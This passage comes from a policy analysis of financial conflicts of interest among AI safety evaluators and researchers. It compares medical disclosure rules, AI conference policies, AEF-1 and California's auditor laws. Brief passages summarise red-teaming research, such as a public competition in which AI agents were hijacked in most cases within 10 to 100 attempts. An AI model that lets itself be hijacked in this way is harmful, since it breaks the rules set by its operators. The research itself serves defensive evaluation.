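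The institution also reports the conflict to the agency that awarded the grant, with the approximate value of the interest and the main points of the plan. If the scientist is one of the project's key staff, the institution must put the details on a public website or supply them within five working days to anyone who asks. If the institution learns of a conflict late, it has 120 days to review whether the conflict biased the research. If it finds bias, it must tell the agency what harm the bias did and how it will limit that harm.

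The rule exempts a researcher's shares in a company that receives the grant. A professor running a PHS-funded study at her university would have to declare a related stake in a private red-teaming company. If that company received the grant and employed her to run the same study, she would not have to declare her shares in it. The rule covers only PHS-funded research, so it excludes most work on AI safety.

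Medical journals ask authors directly about their interests. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a standard form that authors send to the journal, though some journals use their own forms, according to ICMJE's *Disclosure Forms*. The current version, ICMJE's *Disclosure of Interest* (2021), covers all support for the paper itself, as well as other interests from the previous 36 months, such as consulting fees, patents and advisory board seats. Shares and options have a separate line, as in ICMJE's draft of the revised form.

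The form has no minimum value, and people filling it in list companies but not amounts. A founder with 10% of a company and an employee with a few hundred options can therefore give the same answer. The editor decides what to publish and whether to do anything else, and most readers see only a sentence or two at the end of the article.

Open Payments, a US government database, gets its information from companies instead of researchers. Each year, makers of drugs and medical devices report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, and CMS publishes the records. According to CMS's *Reporting Entities*, the companies must include ownership interests held by doctors and their immediate families. Doctors can check the records about them and dispute any they think are wrong.

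CMS's *Data Collection* sets the 2026 reporting threshold at $13.82 for a single payment. A company must report smaller payments only if the year's total exceeds $138.13, and then it must report them all. A company that buys a doctor five $12 lunches in a year reports none of them, but if it buys her twelve, for $144, it reports every one. Options that a doctor receives as pay do not count as an ownership interest until she exercises them.

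The records published in 2026 cover 2025 payments worth $14.67 billion, including $1.25 billion in ownership and investment interests, according to CMS's *Data Overview* (2026). A payment made in January 2025 therefore stayed out of public view for about a year or longer. No similar database shows which AI researchers own shares in evaluators.

### How much researchers leave out

Researchers' disclosures can be checked against a second record of payments. Five makers of artificial hips and knees published lists of the doctors they paid in 2007. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike et al., 2009) compared these lists with the disclosures at the next annual meeting of US orthopaedic surgeons. Participants had disclosed 245 of the 344 payments they received, or 71%.

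The recipients disclosed 79% of payments directly related to their presentations, but only about half of the unrelated ones. When Okike and colleagues asked doctors why they had left payments out, they most often said the payment was unrelated to the talk. Others had misunderstood the rules, and some had disclosed the payment, but the organisers left it out of the programme. Most of these omissions could have happened without any intent to deceive.

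Ahn and colleagues' study of drug trials suggests a similar problem in journals. About 15% of the lead researchers with personal ties to the manufacturer had not disclosed a tie in the trial's publication. The true figure may be higher, because Ahn and colleagues could count undisclosed ties only if they found them in other sources.

Undeclared shares in an AI evaluator would be harder to find. Private companies in the United States generally don't publish lists of their shareholders, and a founder's biography may give her title without mentioning equity. A disclosure rule for AI papers would therefore depend largely on authors' honesty and on what they consider relevant. The orthopaedic surgeons' answers suggest that authors' views of what is relevant could cause more omissions than dishonesty.

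### What readers do with the information

Even a complete disclosure helps readers only if they adjust for it sensibly. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested how doctors respond to disclosures in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent US doctors summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 doctors replied. They randomly varied how well each trial was designed and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health, or named no funder.

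Naming a drug company as the funder in a study summary reduced the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug, compared with naming no funder (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.94). If half the doctors would otherwise have been willing, about 40% would be willing after the disclosure. Doctors also had less confidence in the results and rated the design as less rigorous, although the described methods were the same.

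The doctors marked down well-designed and badly designed trials by similar amounts. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, objected in an editorial, *Believe the Data* (2012). He argued that readers should judge a trial by its methods and data, and that doctors who distrust good industry trials may be slow to adopt useful treatments. His objection is persuasive for a large trial with a public protocol. But the biases described earlier, such as a weak comparison drug or an unpublished failure, often don't show in a summary, so some general suspicion is reasonable, though readers can't work out from a funding statement how suspicious to be.

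Journal reviewers reacted differently. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 1,480 real manuscripts and 838 reviewers. Only a randomly chosen half of the reviewers received the authors' full ICMJE disclosures before writing their reviews.

Reviewers who saw the disclosures gave manuscripts an average score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. Many authors had nothing to declare, which could have hidden an effect, so the researchers looked separately at manuscripts with a declared conflict. Reviewers who knew of the conflict gave these an average of 2.96, and the others gave 2.85. The confidence interval for this difference ran from −0.05 to 0.26, so knowing about a conflict is unlikely to have lowered the scores by more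 than 0.05 points.

Differences between the two experiments could explain their apparently conflicting results. Kesselheim's doctors had a short summary of an unfamiliar drug and little other information, while the reviewers had the whole manuscript and a professional duty to judge its methods. The reviewers also rated the manuscript's quality, not whether they believed its result. They may have correctly decided that a conflict of interest doesn't make a method worse, or they may have failed to look harder for the problems that a conflict makes more likely. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

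Readers of AI safety research are often more like the doctors than the reviewers, because officials and journalists tend to rely on a summary. Unlike the doctors, they also face a bias that can run in either direction, since a founder's shares can give her reason to overstate a danger or to understate it. If a paper says only that its author owns shares in an evaluator, readers don't know which to correct for. They would also need to know whether the paper concerns one of the company's clients.

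### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make advice worse. In the experiment, 147 students played a game in which some of them guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. The guessers saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had examined the jars closely.

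In one group, the advisers earned more if the guesses were accurate. In the other two, they earned more if the guesses were high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The guessers learned about this incentive in only one of these two groups.

| Advisers' payment | Average value advisers suggested | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
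| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical: they guessed $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3.35 when they did not. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, which was more than the extra $2.67 the guessers took off. As a result, the advisers made more money with disclosure than without it, and the guessers made less.

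Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects guessers to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel freer to exaggerate because she has given them fair warning. Either could apply to a founder who opens a talk by mentioning her company and then describes the dangers of AI agents more dramatically than she otherwise would.

The game is a poor model of a scientific paper, though. The advisers could name any figure without giving reasons, they would never meet the guessers again, and nobody would publicly compare their advice with the jars' actual contents. A scientist writing a paper has to show her methods, and her co-authors and rivals may object if she overstates the results. The danger is probably greater in interviews, policy briefings and predictions about future systems, where an expert can strengthen a claim without changing any data.

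In that experiment, the advisers could not turn down the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose between a payment that gave them a reason to mislead the people they advised and one that rewarded good advice. When they had to disclose their choice, more of them turned down the conflicted payment. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, because advisers without a conflict could then say so.

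The advisers apparently cared about looking unbiased, and the easiest way to look unbiased was to have no conflict. Dan Hendrycks's decision to give up his Gray Swan shares within days of press coverage fits this pattern, although he may have had other reasons. A founder whose company exists to sell her expertise would find it harder to give up her stake than an outside adviser with a small grant of options would.

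### Three jobs that disclosure can do

These findings are compatible because disclosure can serve several purposes. It can help readers discount what they read, deter people from taking on a conflict of interest, or give an institution grounds to act, and each purpose depends on different people.

Of the reasons for disclosure, helping readers correct for bias has the weakest evidence. Readers may discount too much, as Drazen feared, or not at all, like the emergency medicine reviewers. If disclosure leads the author to exaggerate, readers may end up worse off than if they had not known about the author's stake. Disclosure still helps the few readers with the skill and time to reanalyse the data, because they know where to look for bias. For AI research, they would also need the test prompts, the failed attempts and the rules for counting a success.

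Disclosure works best as a deterrent when a researcher doesn't yet have the financial interest and can easily refuse it. A professor may turn down stock options in an evaluation company if she knows that every later paper will mention them. But if everyone in a field has similar ties, declaring one does little harm to a researcher's reputation, so disclosure could deter less. Medicine may be an example, since most of the lead researchers in Ahn's sample had such ties even though journals commonly asked about them.

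The PHS rule mainly does the third job. It doesn't depend on readers correcting for the bias, because an official can change who analyses the data or make the scientist sell her shares before the study starts. This avoids the problem that Kesselheim's and John's experiments exposed, if the official is competent and independent. The university in the Gelsinger case was not independent, because it also owned shares in the company. The University of California, which has invested in Arena, would have a similar but smaller conflict if it had to review a researcher's stake in the company.

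None of the experiments on disclosure tested this third job. They measured how readers and advisers behaved, not whether a management plan made research more accurate. The case for such plans is simply that an official can remove a biased person from a decision, while a reader of the finished paper can't.

### What AI conferences and forums ask

AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the two largest for machine learning, NeurIPS and ICML, both have disclosure rules. NeurIPS (2026) requires the final version of a paper to list funding for the work and any financial relationships from the past 36 months that readers might think influenced it. Authors must include relationships with any broadly relevant organisation "regardless of the amount of compensation". Its examples include part-time jobs, speaking fees and a seat on a start-up's advisory board.

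Although the examples don't include shares, the general wording clearly covers a founder's stake, since owning part of a company is a financial relationship with it. But the instructions end with a request for "all sources of revenue paid or promised to be paid", so a founder who takes no salary and has never sold a share could persuade herself that she has no revenue to declare.

Authors also don't have to declare an organisation they list as their primary affiliation. A researcher whose primary affiliation is an evaluator can therefore leave it out of her disclosure statement. If she does, readers learn where she works but not whether she owns 0.01% of the company or 20%. The PHS rule has a similar exception for shares in a company that receives a grant.

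According to NeurIPS's *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors add the statement only after their paper has been accepted. This protects anonymous review, because naming an author's start-up could easily reveal who she is. The timing also prevents reviewers from using the information, though John's experiment suggests that it might not have changed their scores.

ICML collects the information earlier. Its *Peer-review Ethics* policy requires authors to disclose any financial or other substantial conflict of interest when they submit a paper. The program chairs and integrity chair see the disclosure, but reviewers don't, unless the chairs decide that reviewers need some detail to judge the work. The final paper includes a short summary. ICML's example is industry funding for research that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. The policy doesn't mention shares either, but its general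 wording plainly covers a founder's stake in a company that sells the method under test.

Of the two, ICML comes closer to the PHS system, because its chairs learn of the conflict before accepting the paper. But they can do less than a university official. The study is already finished, so they can't appoint a monitor or change who analyses the data.

In 2022, ACM FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, announced a detailed disclosure statement modelled on those of medical journals, which would become compulsory in 2023 (*Funding Sources Disclosure*). Authors would have to describe what each funder did in the design, analysis and writing of a study, and name any organisation they had an interest in that the paper might affect. But the guide that ACM FAccT (2026) issued in August makes a competing-interests statement optional. The only closing statement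 it requires from every author is about the use of generative AI in writing the paper.

Many AI safety papers circulate for months before any conference accepts them. Researchers usually post them first on arXiv, a free online archive that checks submissions but does not peer-review them. Authors must confirm that they wrote the work and have the right to post it, but arXiv's submission terms do not require them to disclose financial interests. By the time a conference adds a disclosure, the paper's main claim may already have appeared in newspapers and policy documents.

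Forums are even less formal. The *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, written for the main online forum on AI risk, advises people writing a first post to introduce their argument clearly and respond to earlier work, but that advice doesn't mention financial interests. The EA Forum, used by effective altruists, adopted its *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* in July 2025, which covers moderators but not people who write posts. Some authors disclose their interests anyway, as Vaniver did when he mentioned his household's stake in OpenAI.

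| Venue | What it asks of authors | Who knows before publication | Whether a founder must declare shares in an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Funding and competing interests | Not the reviewers | Yes on a natural reading, unless the evaluator is her primary affiliation |
| ICML | Conflicts that could reasonably seem to influence the paper | Program chairs and integrity chair | Yes if the paper bears on the company's business |
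| ACM FAccT | Optional competing-interests statement | Not the reviewers | No, under its 2026 author guide |
| arXiv | No question about financial interests in its submission terms | Nobody, unless the author volunteers it | No |
| LessWrong | No mention in its advice on first posts | Nobody, unless the author volunteers it | Left to custom |

### Three papers by founders

Three well-known papers show what a reader can and cannot learn under these rules. They are not a representative sample, and nothing suggests that their authors broke any rule.

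*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence that interrupts a model when its internal activity starts to resemble the activity behind harmful answers. Gray Swan's founders Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson co-wrote the paper, which lists the company among their affiliations. Readers can therefore see that people connected with a security company are reporting good results for a security method. The affiliation doesn't show who owned shares or whether the company planned to sell the method, and an official applying the PHS rule would want to know both.

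Dan Hendrycks is also an author of the paper, which first appeared in June 2024, the month before Gray Swan announced that he would give up his stake. The PHS rule applies to the equity a scientist holds on the day of the disclosure, so a stake he had already given up would not count. NeurIPS's 36-month period would cover it, which makes more sense for work done while he still held the shares.

Gray Swan's business is more directly involved in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports on one of the company's public attack competitions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded, but the paper stresses that most agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries. Both figures are accurate. The second is arguably more useful, because a real attacker can keep trying,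 but it is also better for selling defences.

Readers who see Gray Swan's name on the paper can infer that the authors might prefer the more alarming figure, but they can't know whether the authors would have stressed the other figure if they had owned no shares. The attempt counts are more helpful because readers can use them to calculate the 3% themselves.

The third paper shows how disclosures go out of date. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) described Arena's method of ranking models by public vote about a year before the company existed. Three of its authors later founded the company, but at the time they had no shares to declare. Researchers still cite the paper as the standard account of the method, but someone who reads it in 2026 won't learn from it that three of its authors founded a company that sells evaluations based on that method.

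## What current rules for AI evaluators cover and leave out

The disclosure systems of universities and journals apply to researchers and their papers. Newer rules for AI evaluations cover who may pay for an evaluation, who may control the evaluator and what ties the evaluator's staff may have to the developer. The main ones date from December 2025 to September 2026, when interest in outside assessment was growing quickly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and the industry. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

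Most of these rules cover testers' shares in the developer or the developer's power over the evaluator. They barely cover researchers' shares in their own evaluation companies.

### AEF-1 and its critic

AEF-1 is a 19-page standard for independent evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. The AI Evaluator Forum released it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Neither organisation has shareholders whose interests it could have protected when it worked on the standard.

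The standard prohibits the developer of the system under test from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator may have other conflicts of interest but must "clearly" disclose those relevant to the evaluation. One of the checklist's questions is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

When Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum's ties to the AI industry in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with a second post, arguing that the standard was full of loopholes and ignored the large literature on conflicts of interest. He also complained that about a third of its 39 references were to its authors' own work.

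His best criticism is that the checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or has a job offer. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

Bak-Coleman gave three examples. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. In the third example, the METR evaluator had discussed a job at Anthropic, and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".

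METR disclosed those job talks elsewhere in the same publication, so the "No" was an accurate answer to a question that was too narrow. The Frontier Risk Report is a better example of the problem, because its checklist left out a recent job that many readers would want to know about. Neither example shows that the person's judgement was biased.

Bak-Coleman also invented a character, Andy, who co-founds an AI developer, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator. A relative who invested in the developer funds the evaluator through a charity. During an evaluation of the developer, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of this.

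AEF-1's general duty to report relevant conflicts would arguably still require Andy to disclose the job offer, but it leaves Andy to decide what is relevant. The orthopaedic surgeons who left out payments they thought were unrelated to their talks made the same kind of decision. A specific question leaves less room for such mistakes.

The rule on control has another gap, which came up in Goodfire's case. It covers the developer under test but not that developer's rivals, whose shares the evaluator only has to disclose. Two American heart associations, whose rules Bak-Coleman cites, are stricter when they write treatment guidelines. They treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

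His other complaints are about friends and family, evaluators' hopes of future access, and donors who own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He does not discuss researchers who own shares in the evaluator. The clauses he quotes don't mention these researchers either, because the clauses define independence as independence from developers. A founder who owned 10% of a red-teaming company would have to decide for herself whether her stake was a relevant conflict.

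### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI developers, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter's demands are not binding, but some are stricter than the AEF-1 clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes.

Under the letter's conditions, frontier developers must not own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it. The evaluator must keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest, and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on its findings. The signatories also want developers to protect evaluators from retaliation, and funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report.

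The condition on other business could affect many companies in this market. For example, a company that tests a developer's model might also sell that developer a filter that blocks attacks. If the filter brought in significant income, the company could not serve as an embedded evaluator at that developer. The condition would remove one reason for the company's owners to be lenient, although they would keep their shares.

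The ban on rewards does not clearly cover those shares. It seems aimed at bonuses or promises from the developer. If a founder's company becomes more valuable after an alarming report, she has gained from her findings, but nobody gave her a reward for them. Her shares could still count as a conflict of interest to disclose, if she or her company thought they were one.

Some of the letter's signatories work in the evaluation business, including the chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that test AI models. Any signatory who owns part of an evaluator could gain if every frontier developer followed the letter's policy advice. The Forum lists the signatories' affiliations but not their shareholdings. Many other signatories are academics or work for nonprofits, so financial interest can't explain all of the letter's support.

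### AB 1405, California's register of auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit.

As enacted, California's *AB 1405* covers an audit if it checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, 2026). California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the law would probably cover a company that a developer hires to check its compliance. It probably would not cover a company that attacks a new model to find jailbreaks, or a professor who publishes a paper about them.

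An earlier version of the bill covered only audits that a state statute required. California had no such requirement when the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in July 2025, according to the committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law can also apply to audits that a company commissions voluntarily.

The legislature also changed the rule on financial interests. The earlier version banned an auditor from having any financial interest in the company under audit, other than its pay for the audit. The final law bans any financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest.

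The final rule is stricter than the earlier one in some cases and looser in others. An audit firm with $500 of shares in a large developer would have broken the earlier rule but probably wouldn't break the final one. An audit firm owned by the developer's main rival might have passed under the earlier rule, because it had no financial interest in the developer, but the final rule could disqualify it. AB 1405 may therefore handle ownership by competitors better than AEF-1 does.

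The text is less clear about shares owned by an auditor's staff. The ban applies to the "registered AI auditor", which may be a person, a partnership or a corporation. If a corporation registers and one of its testers owns shares in the developer, it is unclear whether they count as the corporation's interest. The legislature explicitly mentioned individuals in the clauses about jobs, but not in the ban. The agency can adopt further standards on independence, so it could settle the question before the register opens.

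The law almost certainly allows a founder to own shares in the audit company itself. If the company may earn a reasonable fee, its owners may presumably profit from that fee. Otherwise, no company run by its owners could register.

AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work, which restricts one business interest that such owners often have. A company that designed or ran a developer's safety controls can't later audit those controls for compliance with state law. It could still audit other developers and use the audit report, which must describe measures to fix each problem where appropriate, to recommend the kind of controls it sells.

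#### What happened to the 12-month limits

The earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. According to the Senate committee's analysis, these limits were meant to prevent collusion.

The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on job talks during the audit, which suggests that the legislature dropped both limits. The enacted text shows that it dropped one and narrowed the other:

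| | Version of April 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | No audit of a company that employed the auditor in the past 12 months | The same period, but only for individuals who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit |
| During the audit | No specific ban on job talks | Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company |
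| After the audit | No job with the audited company for 12 months | No limit |

Someone who left a developer's advertising department last month could therefore audit the developer's safety controls, unless another interest disqualified her, but a former employee who had run those controls would have to wait a year.

The lack of a limit after the audit matters more for the tester who hopes to move to a developer. In the earlier example, the move would raise her pay by $300,000 a year, so a 12-month ban would have cost her about that much if she had stayed at the evaluator in the meantime. Under the enacted law, she can open negotiations the day after the audit ends. She may therefore still hope to impress a future employer during the audit, even though she can't discuss a job then.

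#### What the public will learn

An auditor that registers under AB 1405 must give its name, contact details, certifications and audit procedures, a list of the California laws under which it does audits, and a description of up to 500 words. The state will publish this information. The law does not require the auditor to list its owners, investors or largest clients. The audit report, which goes to the audited company, must describe the limits of the audit, including any gaps in access or evidence, but the law does not require it to include the auditor's conflicts of interest.

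Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence rules by following their profession's standards. Those standards are much older and more detailed, but they still allow partners to own the audit firm.

Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and the law protects employees who report it. The agency may investigate an auditor and remove it from the register, after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had opposed the bill partly because AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards and a strong framework for auditors' professional conduct. AB 1405 sets some rules on conduct, but the agency or the profession will still have to work out how to do a good audit.

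### SB 813 and payment for results

The other law, SB 813, creates an official status, "independent verification organisation", for organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

An audit that follows a recognised standard can still help a developer who is sued over harm from an AI system, because it is relevant to the case, though it doesn't decide it. The 2025 version would have presumed that a certified developer was not liable, and opponents would have had to rebut that presumption. This would have made certificates very valuable and put more pressure on the organisations that grant them.

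SB 813 is unusually specific about payment. A verification organisation may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but must not accept terms that make any payment, or its size, depend on the results. The rule prohibits a $500,000 fee with a $100,000 bonus for a favourable report, but allows a flat fee of $600,000 if that is a market rate.

The rule doesn't remove the incentive to please a client. Suppose the flat fee is $500,000 and the organisation hopes to win another contract next year worth $2 million. A harsh report that lowered its chance of winning by 20 percentage points would cost it $400,000 in expected revenue, four times the illegal bonus. The rule would not apply, because no contract term links the money to the results.

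Other parts of SB 813 might cover this problem. The organisation must not be controlled by the developer or depend on it for operations or management. It must also identify and manage conflicts of interest, and ensure that financial relationships don't affect its judgement. This duty is broad enough to include a researcher's shares in the developer, dependence on one large client or even a founder's stake in the organisation itself. The agency will decide how much of this to include in its criteria.

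Each verification organisation must also report every year to the agency and the legislature. It must describe changes in its funding sources that are relevant to its independence, so it would probably have to report a large investment by a developer. An ordinary grant of options to a researcher probably wouldn't count as a change in funding.

The people who help write the criteria may have interests of their own. SB 813 requires the agency to consult AI auditors, verification organisations, developers and others as appropriate, and to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consulting them makes sense because few other people understand the work. But the bill has no rule on working group members' financial interests, although California's general ethics laws may apply to some of them.

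### The White House accord and Europe

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on frontier AI safety, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and might lead to federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

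The accord requires independent assessments but does not define independence, according to *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). It also does not say who is qualified to do the assessments or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring a nonprofit with strict rules, while a rival could keep the same promise by hiring a company that had designed the controls under review and agreed to examine only a few of them.

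Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind. She recommends minimum qualifications, outside checks on assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which could help an established firm like hers. The article prominently discloses her connection to Schellman and that the firm provides these services. Readers can also check her main point against the accord, while a claim about private test results would be much harder to check.

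The European Commission's AI Office has examined the question in more detail. It held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report concerns models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for general-purpose models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. It could influence later rules, but it does not require evaluators to disclose or give up shares.

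### Evaluators' own policies

METR and Transluce have stricter rules for themselves than the law will impose, but they are strict about different things. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, while Transluce accepts and discloses them. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. METR applies a more general test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less because of that interest.

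Transluce's rule is easier to apply, because a tester either has a significant interest in the developer or doesn't. METR's test can cover interests that nobody thought to list, including a job offer or a stake in another evaluator. But it requires someone at METR, possibly a friend of the colleague involved, to judge what a reasonable person would think.

Apollo Research, by contrast, can't refuse developers' fees and keep its business. Its main safeguards are the mission directors on its board and a product team separate from its research. These deal with shareholders' influence more directly than the policies of METR and Transluce, which have no shareholders. The safeguards' effect will depend on whether the directors learn about a dispute over a report before Apollo publishes it.

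A nonprofit's leaders may also have interests in other evaluators. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman, and signed the Forum's letter as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Desai, that company offers a certificate for AI agents that involves technical testing. Founders usually own shares, but neither source gives the size of Dattani's holding, if he has one, and nothing suggests that it has affected METR's work. METR's general test could cover such an interest, while a rule limited to shares in developers could not.

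### Which interests each rule covers

The table leaves out the European workshop report, which isn't a rule, and the evaluators' own policies.

| Rule | Tester's shares in the developer | Developer's power over the evaluator | Researcher's shares in the evaluator | Pay that depends on findings | Jobs at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Disclose | Control barred, but not control by a rival | Only if the evaluator considers them a relevant conflict | General duty to disclose | Disclose current jobs |
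| Forum's letter (voluntary) | Disclose and reduce the conflict | Ownership, governance and other significant business barred | Only under the general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts | Barred | General duty to disclose |
| AB 1405 (register by 2029) | Barred if likely to impair independence, but unclear for staff | Barred if likely to impair independence | Almost certainly allowed | Barred if likely to impair independence | No talks during the audit, and a 12-month wait for some former employees |
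| SB 813 (criteria by 2028) | The organisation must manage the conflict | Control and operational dependence barred | Possibly a conflict to manage | Barred | Possibly a conflict to manage |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

The third column has the weakest rules, partly because banning such stakes would make little sense, since somebody has to own an evaluation company. But a rule could require owners to disclose their stakes, and none of these rules clearly does.

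### A founder who publishes and gives advice

Suppose a professor co-founds a red-teaming company and owns 10% of it. She owns no shares in any developer and has no plans to work for one. During one year she does several kinds of work, and different rules apply to each.

In January she publishes a paper on a new way to hijack AI agents. She tested only public models and no developer hired her, so neither California law applies. AEF-1 applies only if she chooses to follow it. She has to disclose her shares if she submits the paper to ICML, because it could help her company's sales, but not if she only posts it on arXiv.

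A safety researcher might own 10% of a company that a developer hires to attack a model before its release. If the company follows AEF-1, it must be free of the developer's control and disclose relevant conflicts. If it also sells the developer a filter, it may fail the Forum's condition on other significant business, though that condition applies only if the developer has agreed to it. The researcher's stake doesn't affect whether the company meets these requirements.

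From 2029, the professor's company may also do a covered audit. It must register, not audit its own filter, and keep its staff from negotiating for jobs with the developer until the audit is over. The register will list the company's name and methods, but not that she owns a tenth of the company or that she wrote the paper in January.

Suppose a state senator asks a safety researcher who owns shares in an evaluation company to help draft a bill requiring developers to commission red-teaming every year. Hendrycks was in a similar position during the debate over SB 1047. None of the rules for evaluators applies to her because she isn't evaluating anything. General lobbying laws may require her to register if someone pays her to argue for the bill. Otherwise, the senator will learn about her shares only if she mentions them or somebody asks.

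She might instead join a working group under SB 813 before the agency publishes its criteria. Her group might recommend automated attacks of the kind her company sells, and the agency might agree. If this added $2 million to the company's annual sales, and investors valued the company at ten times its annual sales, it would be worth $20 million more and her stake $2 million more. The recommendation might also be the best one available, and she might be the person best able to explain why.

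SB 813 would not require her to tell the other members about her shares. If her company later became a verification organisation, it would have to report relevant changes in its funding to the legislature. Its first report would be due at least a year after its designation, long after the group had given its advice.

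## Safeguards stronger than disclosure

A founder can follow every current rule for evaluators and still own a tenth of a company that profits from her advice. Stronger safeguards would require her to give up the shares, bar her from some decisions, change how people and companies are paid, or require someone else to check the results. Most of these safeguards come from fields where the main worry is leniency towards clients. They do less to stop an expert from exaggerating a danger that her company tests for.

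### Giving up the shares

Someone who divests no longer gains when the company grows, though she may still want it to succeed. An outside adviser with a small holding can divest and keep advising, as Dan Hendrycks did at Gray Swan.

If a researcher sells her stake in an evaluation company, and the buyer will pay part of the price later only if the company meets its sales targets, she still profits from a new testing law. If she sells to an AI developer, her conflict of interest ends, but the company now has one because the developer owns part of its evaluator.

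A founder has much more to lose. In the earlier example, the founder's 8% of an evaluator was worth $24 million. If she had to sell quickly at a 25% discount, she would lose $6 million as well as any later growth. Forcing every founder to sell would probably discourage some scientists from starting evaluators. Applying the rule only to people who take government posts or help write testing requirements would affect far fewer founders, and would cover the decisions through which they can most enlarge their own market.

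The case for divestment is stronger when a tester owns shares in the developer under test, since she can do her job just as well without them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which the lead auditor owns no shares directly in the developer, but other team members can keep theirs if they disclose them. So many experts own shares in frontier developers that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Former employees of private developers may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice. Many people have a stake in a developer through an index fund, but it is usually so small that selling it would achieve little.

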